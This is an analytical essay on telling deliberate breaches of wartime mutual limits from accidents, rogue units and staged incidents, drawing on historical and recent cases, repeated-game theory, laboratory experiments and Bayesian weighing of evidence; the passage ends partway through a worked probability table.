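# Telling deliberate breaches of war limits from accidents, rogue units and deception

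## What is a mutual limit in war, and what can an apparent breach be?

Enemies at war usually refrain from some acts against each other. They may spare a city, keep their aircraft on their own side of a river, leave their poison gas in store, or stop firing at an agreed hour. A mutual limit is a restriction that each side keeps, by agreement or tacitly, for as long as the other does. Each side therefore has to watch the other for signs of cheating, but these signs can mislead because missiles stray, crews get lost, officers disobey orders, and governments lie about what happened. Attribution means judging what happened in such a case, who did it, and who, if anyone, ordered it.

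This problem arose on the first morning of the truce that Donald Trump announced between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Mednick, Gambrell and Lidman (2025), in *Israel-Iran ceasefire is in effect, Trump says*, quoted an Israeli military official as saying that Iran had launched two missiles hours after the truce began and that Israel had intercepted both. Iran's military denied firing. Israel's defence minister promised a forceful response to any breach, Middle East Eye reported, while Trump complained about an Israeli attack over one rocket, shot "perhaps by mistake". Israel hit a single Iranian radar and then, after Trump spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, held off from a larger attack.

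The missiles had apparently hurt nobody, so the planner's problem that morning was to work out why they had been fired. If Iran's leaders had ordered the launch, they had abandoned the truce within hours, and Israel could expect more attacks if it didn't respond. If a crew had fired by mistake, or before the order to stop reached it, a heavy Israeli response would have wrecked a truce that Iran's leaders were trying to keep.

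Some escalations pose this problem less sharply. In *Arms and Influence*, a 1960s book excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two reasons for responding to an escalation. The enemy's move may have changed the battle, or a government may want to punish a breach of the rules and warn against another. He thought China entered the Korean War mainly for the first reason, because it needed to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea. A general in that position has to act whatever the enemy intended. The enemy's intention becomes decisive when the reply is meant to punish or warn, and there is hardly any other reason to reply to two intercepted missiles.

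### How enemies settle on a limit

Some limits begin with a public declaration. On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, US President Franklin Roosevelt asked every government that might take part in the fighting to declare that it would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities from the air, provided its opponents observed the same rule. Britain and France welcomed the appeal in a joint declaration, printed in Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament. Adolf Hitler agreed "unconditionally", but then said his order to comply would stand only with "the compliance of our opponents", according to the text of his reply in the Gisborne Herald's *Attitude to Roosevelt* (1939). Germany also said it would observe the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits poison gas in war, but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed it (Hansard, 1939).

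These notes describe conditional restraint, which means keeping a limit only while the enemy keeps it. International humanitarian law has since moved away from such conditions. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require protection "in all circumstances", and the law now leaves little room for reprisals. A government may resume attacks on military targets that a truce had spared, but it may not bomb hospitals because the enemy did. The political scientist Bryan Peeler, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), argues that governments still explain their restraint, and their lapses, by what the other side does. He borrows a distinction from Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, between diffuse reciprocity, a broad expectation that good conduct will bring benefits over time, and specific reciprocity, an immediate exchange in which each side complies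 because the other does. Conditional restraint is specific reciprocity, which needs attribution more than the diffuse kind because each event can release a side from its promise.

Other limits develop without any declaration. According to passages from Schelling that Isegoria reproduces, the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Korean War or bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. Its enemies did not bomb the port area of Pusan or the American bases in Japan, and they attacked American ships at sea only with shore batteries. Within those limits, both armies fought as hard as they could. Each side proposed limits through what it did and did not do, and could enforce them only by threatening to stop observing them.

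In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explained why such bargains take the shape they do. Enemies who can hardly communicate need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not merely in degree. Both sides can guess at and recognise a rule of "no gas", but "some gas" would require them to settle how much, where and against whom, which is hard to do through fighting. He tried the idea out on a small group of people with a map game. Each player commanded a force and had to choose a line for it to occupy, without communicating. The forces clashed if the two lines overlapped or left much ground empty between them. Twenty-eight players drew their line exactly along the river, while the other fifteen drew fourteen different lines. The sample was informal and the players were not in a real war, but the result fits the places where real armies have stopped, such as rivers, coastlines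 and the 38th parallel in Korea.

Schelling also explained why a side might accept a limited defeat rather than break such a rule. Once the rule is gone, the two sides may not find another in time to stop the war from widening.

A simple limit is easy to recognise, but a single accident can break it. One stray missile would break a rule of no missiles at all, whereas it would make little difference under a rule of "not too many missiles". Schelling wrote that an attack across a line drawn at the water's edge amounts to a declaration that the agreement is over. That is reasonable for a deliberate attack, but a lost bomber could cross the same line by mistake.

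### What an apparent breach can turn out to be

An apparent breach is an event that looks like the crossing of a mutual limit, before anyone knows its cause. The possible explanations are these:

- An ordered breach, which the enemy's leadership intended and authorised. In September 1939 Hitler's headquarters announced that German forces would bombard open towns in Poland, and The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took this as Germany's delayed answer to Roosevelt.
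- A navigational or technical error. A crew mistakes one town for another, a guidance system fails, or a missile lands after a deadline though its crew launched it before, which the Washington Examiner's *Iran gets final word before ’12 Day War’ ceasefire* (2025) thought possible of Iran's last barrage before the June truce.
- An unauthorised breach, a deliberate crossing by a unit or commander who acts without orders from the leadership or against them. Officers of Japan's Kwantung Army moved to seize the Chinese city of Mukden in September 1931 without authority from Tokyo.
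- Collateral damage, harm to a protected place or person from an attack on a permitted target. Bombing instructions that the British Embassy (1939) in Washington passed on gave the example of a troop transport alongside a commercial wharf: unquestionably a military objective, but one that a bomber might not be able to hit without killing civilians in the town.
- A staged incident, which someone fakes or arranges so that another party takes the blame. On 31 August 1939 SS men posing as Poles attacked a German radio station at Gleiwitz.
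- An event that never happened, or fire from one's own side. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after a reported second attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, an attack that historians now agree did not take place.

A single event can fit more than one of these. The officers at Mukden acted without Tokyo's authorisation, and they also staged the explosion they used as a pretext against China. A government that has ordered a breach will often want it to pass for something milder, and collateral damage offers the best cover. In a passage Isegoria quotes, Schelling remarked that a side doing badly could inflict a great deal of punitive damage "in the guise of tactical warfare" by choosing nominally military targets.

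Poland shows how an innocent explanation for civilian deaths can become less plausible. By 2 September 1939, according to the Gisborne Herald, the Polish government was saying that civilian losses made German compliance doubtful. Losses alone could not prove a breach, since Hitler had promised only to confine his air force to military objectives, and raids on military objectives kill civilians. The telegram that Roosevelt (1939) acknowledged on 18 September, in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, included the more telling detail that the bombed towns and villages had "no considerable military objective". Without a permitted target nearby, collateral damage is no longer a plausible explanation, although error and disobedience remain possible. The announcement from Hitler's own headquarters ruled those out, but few governments make such announcements.

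### Three questions that attribution runs together

People who ask "who did this?" usually want to know what happened, whose weapon it was, and who decided to use it there. The answers come from different evidence, so a planner can be certain of one while knowing almost nothing about the next.

One example of an apparent breach is the explosion that killed two Poles in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, on 15 November 2022. Interfax-Ukraine put the impact at 15:40, during a massive Russian bombardment of Ukraine. Poland belongs to NATO, and Russia and the alliance had so far kept their forces from fighting each other directly. It was soon clear that a missile had come down. Its Soviet design did not show who had fired it, because Ukraine's army uses Soviet-designed missiles too. Poland's justice minister said the missile was Soviet-made "but it belonged to the Ukrainian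 military", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* (2023).

Investigators concluded that the missile was Ukrainian partly because of its range. The S-300 missile could fly 75 to 90 kilometres, and the Kyiv Independent (2023) reported in an earlier article that even Russian batteries in Belarus would have been at least 150 kilometres from the village. By the investigators' account, nobody decided to strike Poland. Ukrainian crews fired two interceptors at incoming Russian missiles. One hit its target, and the other flew on into Poland after its self-destruct mechanism failed for reasons the experts could not explain. The Kyiv Independent noted that Kyiv denied the missile was Ukrainian. Poland's president accepted that it was, but still held Russia ultimately to blame because the interceptors were fired in response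 to Russia's bombardment. That moral judgement is defensible, but it would have been a poor reason to treat the explosion as a Russian attack on NATO.

The landmine that maimed a Thai soldier on the Cambodian border on 10 November 2025 has more possible explanations. The two countries had signed a truce in Malaysia in late October. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying fresh mines and Cambodia denied it, though Malaysia's foreign minister said that a regional team had found the mines to be new, Reuters reported. Even if they were new, they may have been laid before the truce. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release on the Findings of the ASEAN Observation Team* (2025) dated the laying only to "the recent period of heightened tensions", partly because Cambodian forces had used the area as a base during the armed clashes, which took place in July. If Cambodian soldiers laid the mines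 then, they did not breach the October truce by doing so, and Cambodia had at most been slow to clear them. If soldiers laid them in November, they may have had orders from Phnom Penh or only from an anxious local commander. Even the ministry's account, which it had every reason to slant in Thailand's favour, does not address who gave the order.

### Fog of war, and two ways of being wrong

Soldiers use the term "fog of war" for the shortage of reliable knowledge during fighting. Reports can come late, as when Polish prosecutors' findings on Przewodów became public ten months after the explosion, and the inquiry later stopped for lack of Ukrainian cooperation, according to Amru, in *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*. They also come in pieces, so that two days after the explosion Gasyna (2022), a scholar of Polish culture following the country's press,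 was still describing two missiles that had struck the grain depot. Reports can contradict each other too. For the morning of 24 June 2025, Trump spoke of one rocket and the Israeli official of two missiles, while the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, counted three, in one attack six minutes after the truce took effect and another more than three hours later. One would expect a launch six minutes past the deadline if the order to stop had reached a crew late, but a launch more than three hours past it is harder to explain that way. A planner who had heard only of the first attack would therefore have judged Iran more kindly than one who had heard of both.

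Under these conditions a planner can make two errors. The first is to punish an enemy who kept the limit. The enemy then sees what looks like an unprovoked breach and has reason to cross the same or a similar limit himself, so a single misreading can end a bargain both sides wanted. The second is to excuse an enemy who broke the limit. That enemy benefits from the breach and learns that he can explain away the next one with a denial or a story about a faulty missile.

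With the same evidence, a government that demands stronger proof before it replies will punish fewer innocent enemies but excuse more guilty ones. Only better evidence reduces both risks, and gathering it takes time. Thailand suspended its truce with Cambodia on the day of the mine blast, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, while investigators were still trying to determine whether the mine was new or left over from past conflicts, Arise News reported. Two days later, Thai and Cambodian soldiers exchanged fire. Waiting was also dangerous, because if Cambodia really was laying mines, more Thai patrols would have walked onto them. In December, when the two countries were fighting again, Trump called the explosion an accident and the Thai prime minister replied that it definitely was not, Fortune (2025) reported.

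Israel's single strike on a radar was an attempt to avoid both errors by punishing Iran without ending the truce. Such a limited reply does less harm if it turns out to be mistaken, but an enemy who never ordered the missiles will still count it as a breach. Iranian state television soon accused Israel of carrying out strikes of its own.

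## Why can one misread breach undo a mutual limit?

Iran's leaders may not have ordered the missiles of 24 June 2025. If they had then retaliated for Israel's strike on the radar, Israel would have taken the retaliation for another Iranian breach and might have struck again, even though neither government wanted the truce to end. Game theorists study this kind of chain of retaliation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players face the same choice many times.

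In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, which here means keeping a mutual limit or crossing it. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both keep the limit (R, the reward) and 1 point if both cross it (P, the punishment). If only one crosses, that player gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the other gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). In a single round, a player scores more by crossing, whatever the other does. Repetition changes the calculation because a player who crosses in one round may lose the other's restraint in later rounds.

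Tit-for-tat is the simplest form of conditional restraint. A player keeps the limit in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy won a tournament of computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980, but in that tournament every program saw exactly what the others had done, and no program made a move by mistake.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

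Noise is the chance that a player makes a move it did not intend, or that the other player misreads a move. Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat and A crosses the limit by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | crosses, by mistake | keeps | 5 and 0 |
| 3 | keeps | crosses, answering round 2 | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | crosses, answering round 3 | keeps | 5 and 0 |
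| 5 | keeps | crosses, answering round 4 | 0 and 5 |

The two sides now take turns striking each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until there is another mistake. If the side due to strike fails to do so, both go back to keeping the limit. If the side due to hold back strikes by mistake, both cross the limit in every round until a third mistake.

One might expect that very rare errors would do little harm, but in the long run their frequency makes no difference. Let *c* be the share of moves that keep the limit, and *e* the chance that an error reverses any given move. Every move copies an earlier one unless an error reverses it, so over a long enough game

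*c* = *c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)*e*,

which gives *c* = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. The average payoff falls to 2.25. An error rate of one in a thousand buys a long peace before the first accident, but the players then wait just as long for the lucky accident that might end their feud.

Even one half is probably too optimistic for war. That figure depends on errors turning attacks into restraint as easily as they turn restraint into attacks, but a raid cancelled by bad weather seldom looks like an offer of peace. If errors produce only apparent breaches, nothing restarts cooperation, and two tit-for-tat players end up crossing the limit in every round.

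### Forgiving some breaches, or admitting one's own

The simplest repair is to let some breaches pass. A player of generous tit-for-tat answers most breaches in kind but forgives a fixed share of them, chosen at random. Per Molander in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992, worked out how large that share can be. It is the smaller of two numbers:

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

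The first number concerns an enemy who crosses the limit once and then goes back to keeping it. He gains 2 points in the round when he crosses, but in the next round he gets nothing instead of 3 if his victim answers in kind. He breaks even if the victim answers two times in three, so the victim can forgive at most one breach in three without rewarding him. The second number concerns an enemy who crosses in every round and gets 5 points when the victim forgives him and 1 otherwise. If the victim forgives half the time, he averages 3 points, the same as a player who keeps the limit. The second number is therefore 1/2, and the smaller of the two is 1/3.

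At that rate, each mistake leads to an average of two acts of retaliation before both sides return to the limit. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the two sides observe the limit on about 97 per cent of their moves, against 50 per cent under plain tit-for-tat. A generous player also doesn't need to judge whether a breach was deliberate. But he still punishes two in three innocent mistakes and leaves one in three deliberate breaches unanswered.

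Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who crosses the limit by mistake accepts one retaliation in kind without hitting back. In the example above, B would still cross the limit in round 3, but both sides would keep it in round 4, ending the feud. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition through tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. They found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but that contrition restored cooperation faster among players who had.

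A cheat can't exploit contrition, because the victim still retaliates for every breach. But contrition fails when the offender doesn't know that it broke the limit. A government whose own crew fired without telling it will mistake the punishment for an unprovoked attack. So will a government that kept the limit but whose enemy thinks it didn't. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on rivals who remember the same conflict differently, describes the result: each side believes that the other owes it an apology, so neither apologises. According to the article, standard theories of cooperation usually assume that both players know the same history.

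Wu and Axelrod also considered a strategy called Pavlov, under which a player changes his move whenever his last payoff was low. After A crosses the limit by mistake in round 2, B switches to crossing it too. Both do badly in round 3, so both go back to keeping the limit. This works in theory, but a government would have to resume restraint immediately after a round in which both sides attacked.

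### How a cheat can use forgiveness

An enemy who knows which breaches a player will forgive can commit them without punishment. Under a rule called tit-for-two-tats, a player retaliates only when the other has crossed the limit twice in a row, so an enemy who crosses it every second round never provokes retaliation. With the payoffs above, he averages 4 points a round and his victim 1.5. In war he would space out his breaches and blame each on a faulty missile or a lost pilot. Random forgiveness is harder to abuse, because the enemy can't tell in advance which breach the victim will overlook.

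The victim can also judge a breach by the enemy's record. *Accident or Intention*, by Au and Nau, describes a computer player that does this. It learns how the other player normally behaves and treats a sudden departure as a probable accident unless it persists. In the noisy section of a 2005 tournament, a program built this way placed first among the entries that did not collude in teams. The weakness of this method is that an enemy with a clean record can commit one deliberate breach without being punished, and he can time it for when it helps him most.

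### Punishing when nobody cheated

Generous players forgive a breach because it may have been innocent. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed why players may have to punish even when they are certain a breach was innocent. They studied a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, not what the others produce, and the price may fall because a member cheated or because customers bought less.

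In Green and Porter's solution, the firms limit their output until the price drops below a certain level. They then compete freely for a fixed period before limiting output again. If the period is long enough to make cheating unprofitable, no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this, but they still fight each price war because cheating would pay if low prices went unpunished.

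This example of a truce uses invented numbers. Each side gets 3 points for a round of peace and 1 for a round of open fighting, so it loses 2 points whenever a round is spent fighting. Cheating gains a side 2 points. Something that looks like a breach happens in 5 per cent of rounds when both sides keep the truce, and in 50 per cent when one side cheats. If two rounds of fighting follow every apparent breach, cheating adds 45 percentage points to the chance of losing 4 points. That is an expected loss of 1.8, which is less than the gain, so it would not deter a cheat. Three rounds raise the expected loss to 2.7, which is enough. But an apparent breach occurs about once in every twenty rounds of peace, so two governments that never cheat would still spend about 3 rounds in every 23 fighting.

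Better attribution would greatly reduce the fighting needed to deter breaches. If false alarms occurred in 1 per cent of rounds and real breaches were detected 90 per cent of the time, two rounds of fighting would be enough to deter, and the sides would fight in about 2 per cent of rounds instead of 13. They would still be tempted to skip the punishment, because two governments that can talk to each other would hardly want to fight for three rounds over an event both know was an accident. But if each expects the other to relent, the threat no longer deters.

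### How a spiral starts, and why it ends

Green and Porter's firms understand one another's motives. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) model two groups that lack this certainty and act in turn. Each group is either normal or, with a small probability, bad. A bad group always attacks, while a normal group prefers peace if it expects peace and fighting if it expects to be attacked. When its turn comes, a normal group knows nothing about the past except an unreliable signal of what the other group last did. The signal sometimes makes a peaceful act look like an attack, but never the reverse.

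A single misperception can set off a spiral of attacks. One group wrongly believes it has been attacked, becomes more suspicious and attacks the other. The second group sees a real attack, cannot tell whether it is a reply to something its own people seemed to do, and attacks in turn. The fighting continues because the groups have limited memory. If one group discovered that its own misread act had started the fighting, it would realise that the fighting was no evidence of the enemy's character, and it would try peace again.

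The spiral ends because fighting gradually loses its value as evidence. Write μ₀ for the initial probability that the other group is bad, π for the chance of a misperception, and *t* for the number of occasions on which a spiral could have started. A group that sees an attack should then believe that the other is bad with probability

μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)].

Suppose a group initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the other group is inherently aggressive, and a peaceful act has a 5 per cent chance of being mistaken for an attack. An apparent attack on the first occasion raises the suspicion to 69 per cent. An attack on the tenth occasion supports a suspicion of only 22 per cent, because an accident has probably started a spiral by then. When suspicion falls low enough, one group risks a peaceful act, and if the other is not inherently aggressive, peace holds until the next misperception.

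Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this pattern in Colombia. Mobs rioted in Bogotá after the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948. The Conservatives took the riots for a Liberal move against them, and civil war followed. Hard-liners helped broker a power-sharing agreement in 1957, which brought a durable peace. The case illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because exhaustion could also end a civil war this way.

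As with tit-for-tat, making errors rarer does not solve the problem. When misperceptions are very rare, an apparent attack is strong evidence of a bad enemy, so the rare spiral lasts a very long time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that as the chance of error approaches zero, the loss from conflict between two normal groups does too only if the initial suspicion also becomes very small. A planner who has excellent sensors but already distrusts the enemy would therefore be slow to recover from a false alarm.

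### What people do when moves go wrong

People who play these games for money are more patient than tit-for-tat. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play in anonymous pairs at a Harvard laboratory. After each round the pair had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In the main sessions the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew these odds, and the computer told them when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the one their partner had chosen. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session.

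When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, no stable arrangement for cooperating existed in theory, and people cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. With higher benefits they did so in 49 to 61 per cent. The researchers also varied the error rate in the sessions with the 8-point benefit:

| Chance that a move goes wrong | None | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which players cooperated | 78% | 82% | 59% |
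| Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperating after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

An error rate of one in sixteen did not reduce cooperation, because players allowed for it. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that, with errors at one in eight, only 7 per cent of these players used tit-for-tat, while most followed rules that let at least one defection go unpunished. They found no sign of the Pavlov strategy in any session with that error rate.

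Leniency also did well, though among players who did not set out to exploit it. Against the mix of strategies that people actually used, tit-for-two-tats would have scored nearly 30 points a game, and constant defection, which 23 per cent of players chose, about 21. A player who opened with a defection and then switched to tit-for-two-tats would have scored slightly more than with any of those strategies, but nobody seems to have tried it. A general staff with months to study its enemy's habits might find what these players missed in 90 minutes. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2016.

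A further experiment shows how much it helps to know what the other side meant. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) ran new sessions in which players saw both the move their partner chose and the move that resulted. They compared these with sessions in which players saw only the result, and with sessions without errors. The comparison covered 338 people, many of them from the earlier experiment.

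| Rounds in which players cooperated | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit (partner gets 3) | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| High benefit (partner gets 8) | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Making intentions visible offset essentially all the harm from errors. It also allowed players to cooperate at the low benefit, where no stable arrangement was possible when intentions were hidden. The researchers ran the sessions with visible intentions later, so players were not randomly assigned to the two versions, but the gap at the low benefit is large.

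When the chosen move and the result differed, 82 per cent of the next moves followed the intended move. But at the low benefit, about 15 per cent of players punished accidents as well as deliberate defections. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked falling behind their partner, or feared that the partner would expect them to misunderstand and would therefore defect next. That fear would make sense in war too. A government that knows its missile has strayed may put its forces on alert against a reprisal, and the enemy may take the alert for preparation to attack.

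Enemies can rarely see each other's intentions, so they must rely on what the other side says. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players announce which move they had meant to make, and players were free to lie. Most messages were honest, though most players lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when it brought high returns and lowered it when returns were low. By analogy, denying intent should help most when both sides gain a lot from the limit, and a government that gains little from it should not expect the other side to put much trust in its denial.

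### What these games leave out of war

Players in the laboratory knew exactly how often moves went wrong, but a planner has to guess, and the rate changes as crews tire and commanders lose touch with their units. An enemy can also make his breaches look like accidents, so that errors seem more common and the planner may forgive more of them.

The games also have the same stakes in every round. The forgiveness rate of 1/3 assumes that a victim can recover its losses in the next round. If a surprise attack could destroy an air force on the ground, there might be no next round in which to punish it, and forgiving one such breach in three would be reckless. When a breach does almost no damage, like the two missiles that Israel intercepted, the victim can forgive much more often than the formula allows.

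Governments have more options than players in these games, who must cooperate or defect at once. Israel's strike on a single radar, for example, fell between full retaliation and restraint, and a government can often delay its response while investigators work. Participants in the first experiment averaged 1.3 seconds per decision and earned about 22 dollars a session. Their patience shows that people can allow for error when they know it is common, but it is weak evidence of how a cabinet would respond after watching its own citizens die.

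Each side in these games is also a single player. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the misperceptions in their model could also represent attacks by extremists on behalf of a peaceful group, but the group's leaders in the model cannot arrest or restrain them. The political scientist James Morrow's model of the laws of war is closer to a real army because soldiers in it may violate those laws on their own.

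Most of the strategies above work by counting breaches. But a planner usually also has evidence about the particular breach, and can set an evidence threshold, the probability of an ordered breach above which answering in kind is better than holding back. Sandeep Baliga and others have modelled this trade-off. In the laboratory the computer displayed what the other player had meant to do, whereas a planner has to infer it from debris, flight paths and intercepted radio traffic.

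## What evidence tells one explanation of a breach from another?

A piece of evidence helps a planner choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. A single crater in a hospital courtyard does little to distinguish an aimed shell from a stray one, because both leave the same kind of crater. Five craters there make stray fire hard to believe, but they would look the same whether or not the gunner had orders from his capital.

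Many examples come from southern Lebanon in 2026, when Israel and the armed group Hezbollah fought around the posts of UNIFIL, the United Nations peacekeeping force there. The ban on attacking peacekeepers is not strictly a mutual limit, since it binds each side whatever the other does, but investigators had to ask the same questions about each hit. *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026), a report by the UN Secretary-General on the four months to 20 June, lists seven peacekeepers killed and 32 injured, and describes what investigators could establish about how they were hit.

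### Whose weapon it was and where it came from

Fragments usually identify the munition, and the munition identifies the shooter if only one side could have fired it. Russia and Ukraine both had Soviet-designed missiles, so the type alone could not show which of them fired the one that landed at Przewodów. A tank shell in southern Lebanon is more informative, because Hezbollah does not use tanks there. The type of weapon also affects how likely an error is. An unguided rocket can land hundreds of metres from where its crew aimed, whereas a guided missile that hits a protected building was probably aimed at it, though whoever aimed it may have picked the wrong building by mistake.

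A shell that lands at an angle leaves a lopsided crater, from which investigators can estimate the direction of fire. They can trace that direction back on a map as far as the weapon's range, but they also need to know who held the ground along that line at the time. When somebody fired on the observation tower of a UN post near Blida on 18 March, the UN recorded that the fire came from the east, did not say who was responsible, and opened an investigation.

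Radar can trace a shell back towards its launch point. UNIFIL's radars detected more than 59,000 trajectories in those four months, but they cannot detect tank rounds, air-launched missiles, portable anti-tank missiles or small-arms fire, so the lack of a radar track does not show that a tank crew didn't fire. Even a good track may not identify who fired. On 3 June the radars tracked three projectiles from north of the Litani River to the area of a UN post near Marjayoun, where an explosion killed one peacekeeper and injured two. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in a Hebrew news flash for Ynet that Israel's army blamed a Hezbollah launch, but in July the UN had still not determined who was responsible. One possible reason is that Israel had announced on 30 May that its troops had crossed the Litani, so a launch point north of the river no longer ruled them out.

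This kind of physical evidence can show that a reported attack never happened, or that a shell came from the supposed victim's own lines, unless somebody planted the fragments. It can hardly ever show whether a breach was ordered or unauthorised, because the crew would fire the same gun from the same place either way.

### What the crew was aiming at

Repeated hits are the usual evidence that a crew aimed at the spot it struck, because stray shells scatter. But even several direct hits in a few minutes do not show that the crew knew what was there.

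Hits spread over several weeks are harder to interpret. Israeli fire struck an accommodation building and a tower at UN position 8-30, near Mays al-Jabal, on 13 March. An artillery shell hit the wall by its main gate on 19 March, and heavy machine-gun fire hit its living quarters on 25 March. A single faulty gunsight could not explain hits from different weapons on different days. But a post in the middle of a battlefield would take hits like these even if nobody aimed at it, and on 2 April a bullet, probably a ricochet, injured a peacekeeper there during a clash between the two sides. A planner would learn more by checking whether other posts equally close to the fighting were hit as often.

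Evidence of a permitted target near the people or property hit helps to identify collateral damage. On 7 April, a UNIFIL patrol near At Tiri saw a rocket launched beside it. Shortly afterwards, Israeli fire aimed at the launcher landed within 20 metres of the patrol and injured six peacekeepers. The peacekeepers had seen the launcher, a permitted target, themselves, so the evidence for it did not depend on Israel's account.

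Misidentification is an unlikely explanation when the attackers could plainly see what they were attacking. UNIFIL (2026) complained on 12 April that Israeli soldiers had blocked a road in Bayada and twice rammed its vehicles with a tank. The soldiers must have known whom they were ramming, though they may have acted without orders. The UN human rights office reasoned similarly about other victims. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Israeli strikes had deliberately killed "clearly identifiable" rescue workers and journalists, according to Arab News' *UN accuses Israel and Hezbollah of war crimes*. The Irish Times' *Israel committed war crimes in Lebanon, UN investigation says* (2026) noted that Israel called the report biased and has said in such cases that it was aiming at Hezbollah infrastructure. The inference depends on what the attackers could see at the time, because a red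 cross that is obvious in a photograph the next morning may have been invisible through a thermal sight at night.

A planner can also ask what the enemy stood to gain. By late 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026), UNIFIL was one of the few independent bodies still reporting on violations in the area Israel occupied. That would give Israel a reason to want the peacekeepers gone. Motive alone is weak evidence, because a government at war has some motive for almost any breach. A target with no value to the enemy is more informative, because it makes an ordered breach harder to explain.

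Timing can suggest that a breach was accidental or that it was deliberate. A shot fired seconds after incoming fire looks like a hasty reply, and one fired six minutes after a truce began may mean that an order arrived late. Simultaneous attacks need a plan, which makes an accident or a rogue unit less likely. On 8 April Israel's army said that it had struck more than 100 Hezbollah targets in ten minutes. Even without that statement, strikes across half of Lebanon would not have looked like the work of one disobedient squadron.

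### Who made the decision

An intercepted order is the most direct evidence of who decided on an attack. If the order was "fire at the missile team" and a shell hit a UN post, that suggests an error. An order to "fire at the UN post" rules out an error, but it shows intent only at the level of the officer who gave it. If he was a battalion commander, his government may have known nothing about it. The absence of an intercept means little, because the order may have gone by cable or by hand.

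Leaders sometimes announce their orders publicly, so intercepted messages aren't needed to prove them. On 22 March Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said that he and Prime Minister Netanyahu had ordered the army to speed up the destruction of homes in Lebanese border villages. Arab News reported that the UN human rights office later traced intent in the destruction of villages to the top of the Israeli command, relying partly on Katz's public statements. The UN's findings on the shells that hit its own posts contain no evidence of that kind.

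A government's conduct after a breach can help show whether it ordered the breach. Leaders who never wanted it have reason to investigate it, apologise, pay the victims and stop it from happening again. Leaders who did want it can do some of these things too, so the steps that are harder for them to take are better evidence. An apology is easy, particularly once the victim can prove who fired. Putting a popular officer on trial or handing over a tank's radio recordings is harder. A second attack after the leadership has learned of the first suggests that the breach was deliberate, but it may also mean that the leaders have lost control of the unit.

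A government's denial is weak evidence that it breached a limit deliberately, because accidents can embarrass governments too. Kyiv denied that the missile that hit Przewodów was Ukrainian, although investigators concluded that it was a stray Ukrainian interceptor.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Before examining a particular breach, a planner needs a base rate, which is how often each explanation proves right in similar cases. That rate depends on which cases the planner counts. The New Arab's *UN peacekeepers in Lebanon allege surge in Israeli violence toward them* (2026) described an internal report by one of the countries that supply troops to UNIFIL. The report counted one incident of "aggressive behaviour" by Israeli forces in January 2025 and 27 in December. A planner who took January as normal would expect far less deliberate harassment than one who took December. Neither month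 is a good guide to March 2026, when open war had resumed and much more ammunition was being fired, which produces more accidents as well as more opportunities for deliberate attacks.

The base rates serve as prior probabilities, or priors. The planner then estimates a likelihood for each explanation: the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. Bayes' rule combines them. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of all the products:

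P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) / sum of the same product over every explanation.

In this invented example, enemy shells hit a protected post. The planner learns that the post took repeated direct hits, and later that the enemy promptly opened an inquiry and offered compensation.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of repeated hits | Probability after the hits | Likelihood of inquiry and offer | Probability after both |
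|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered breach | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Unauthorised breach | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
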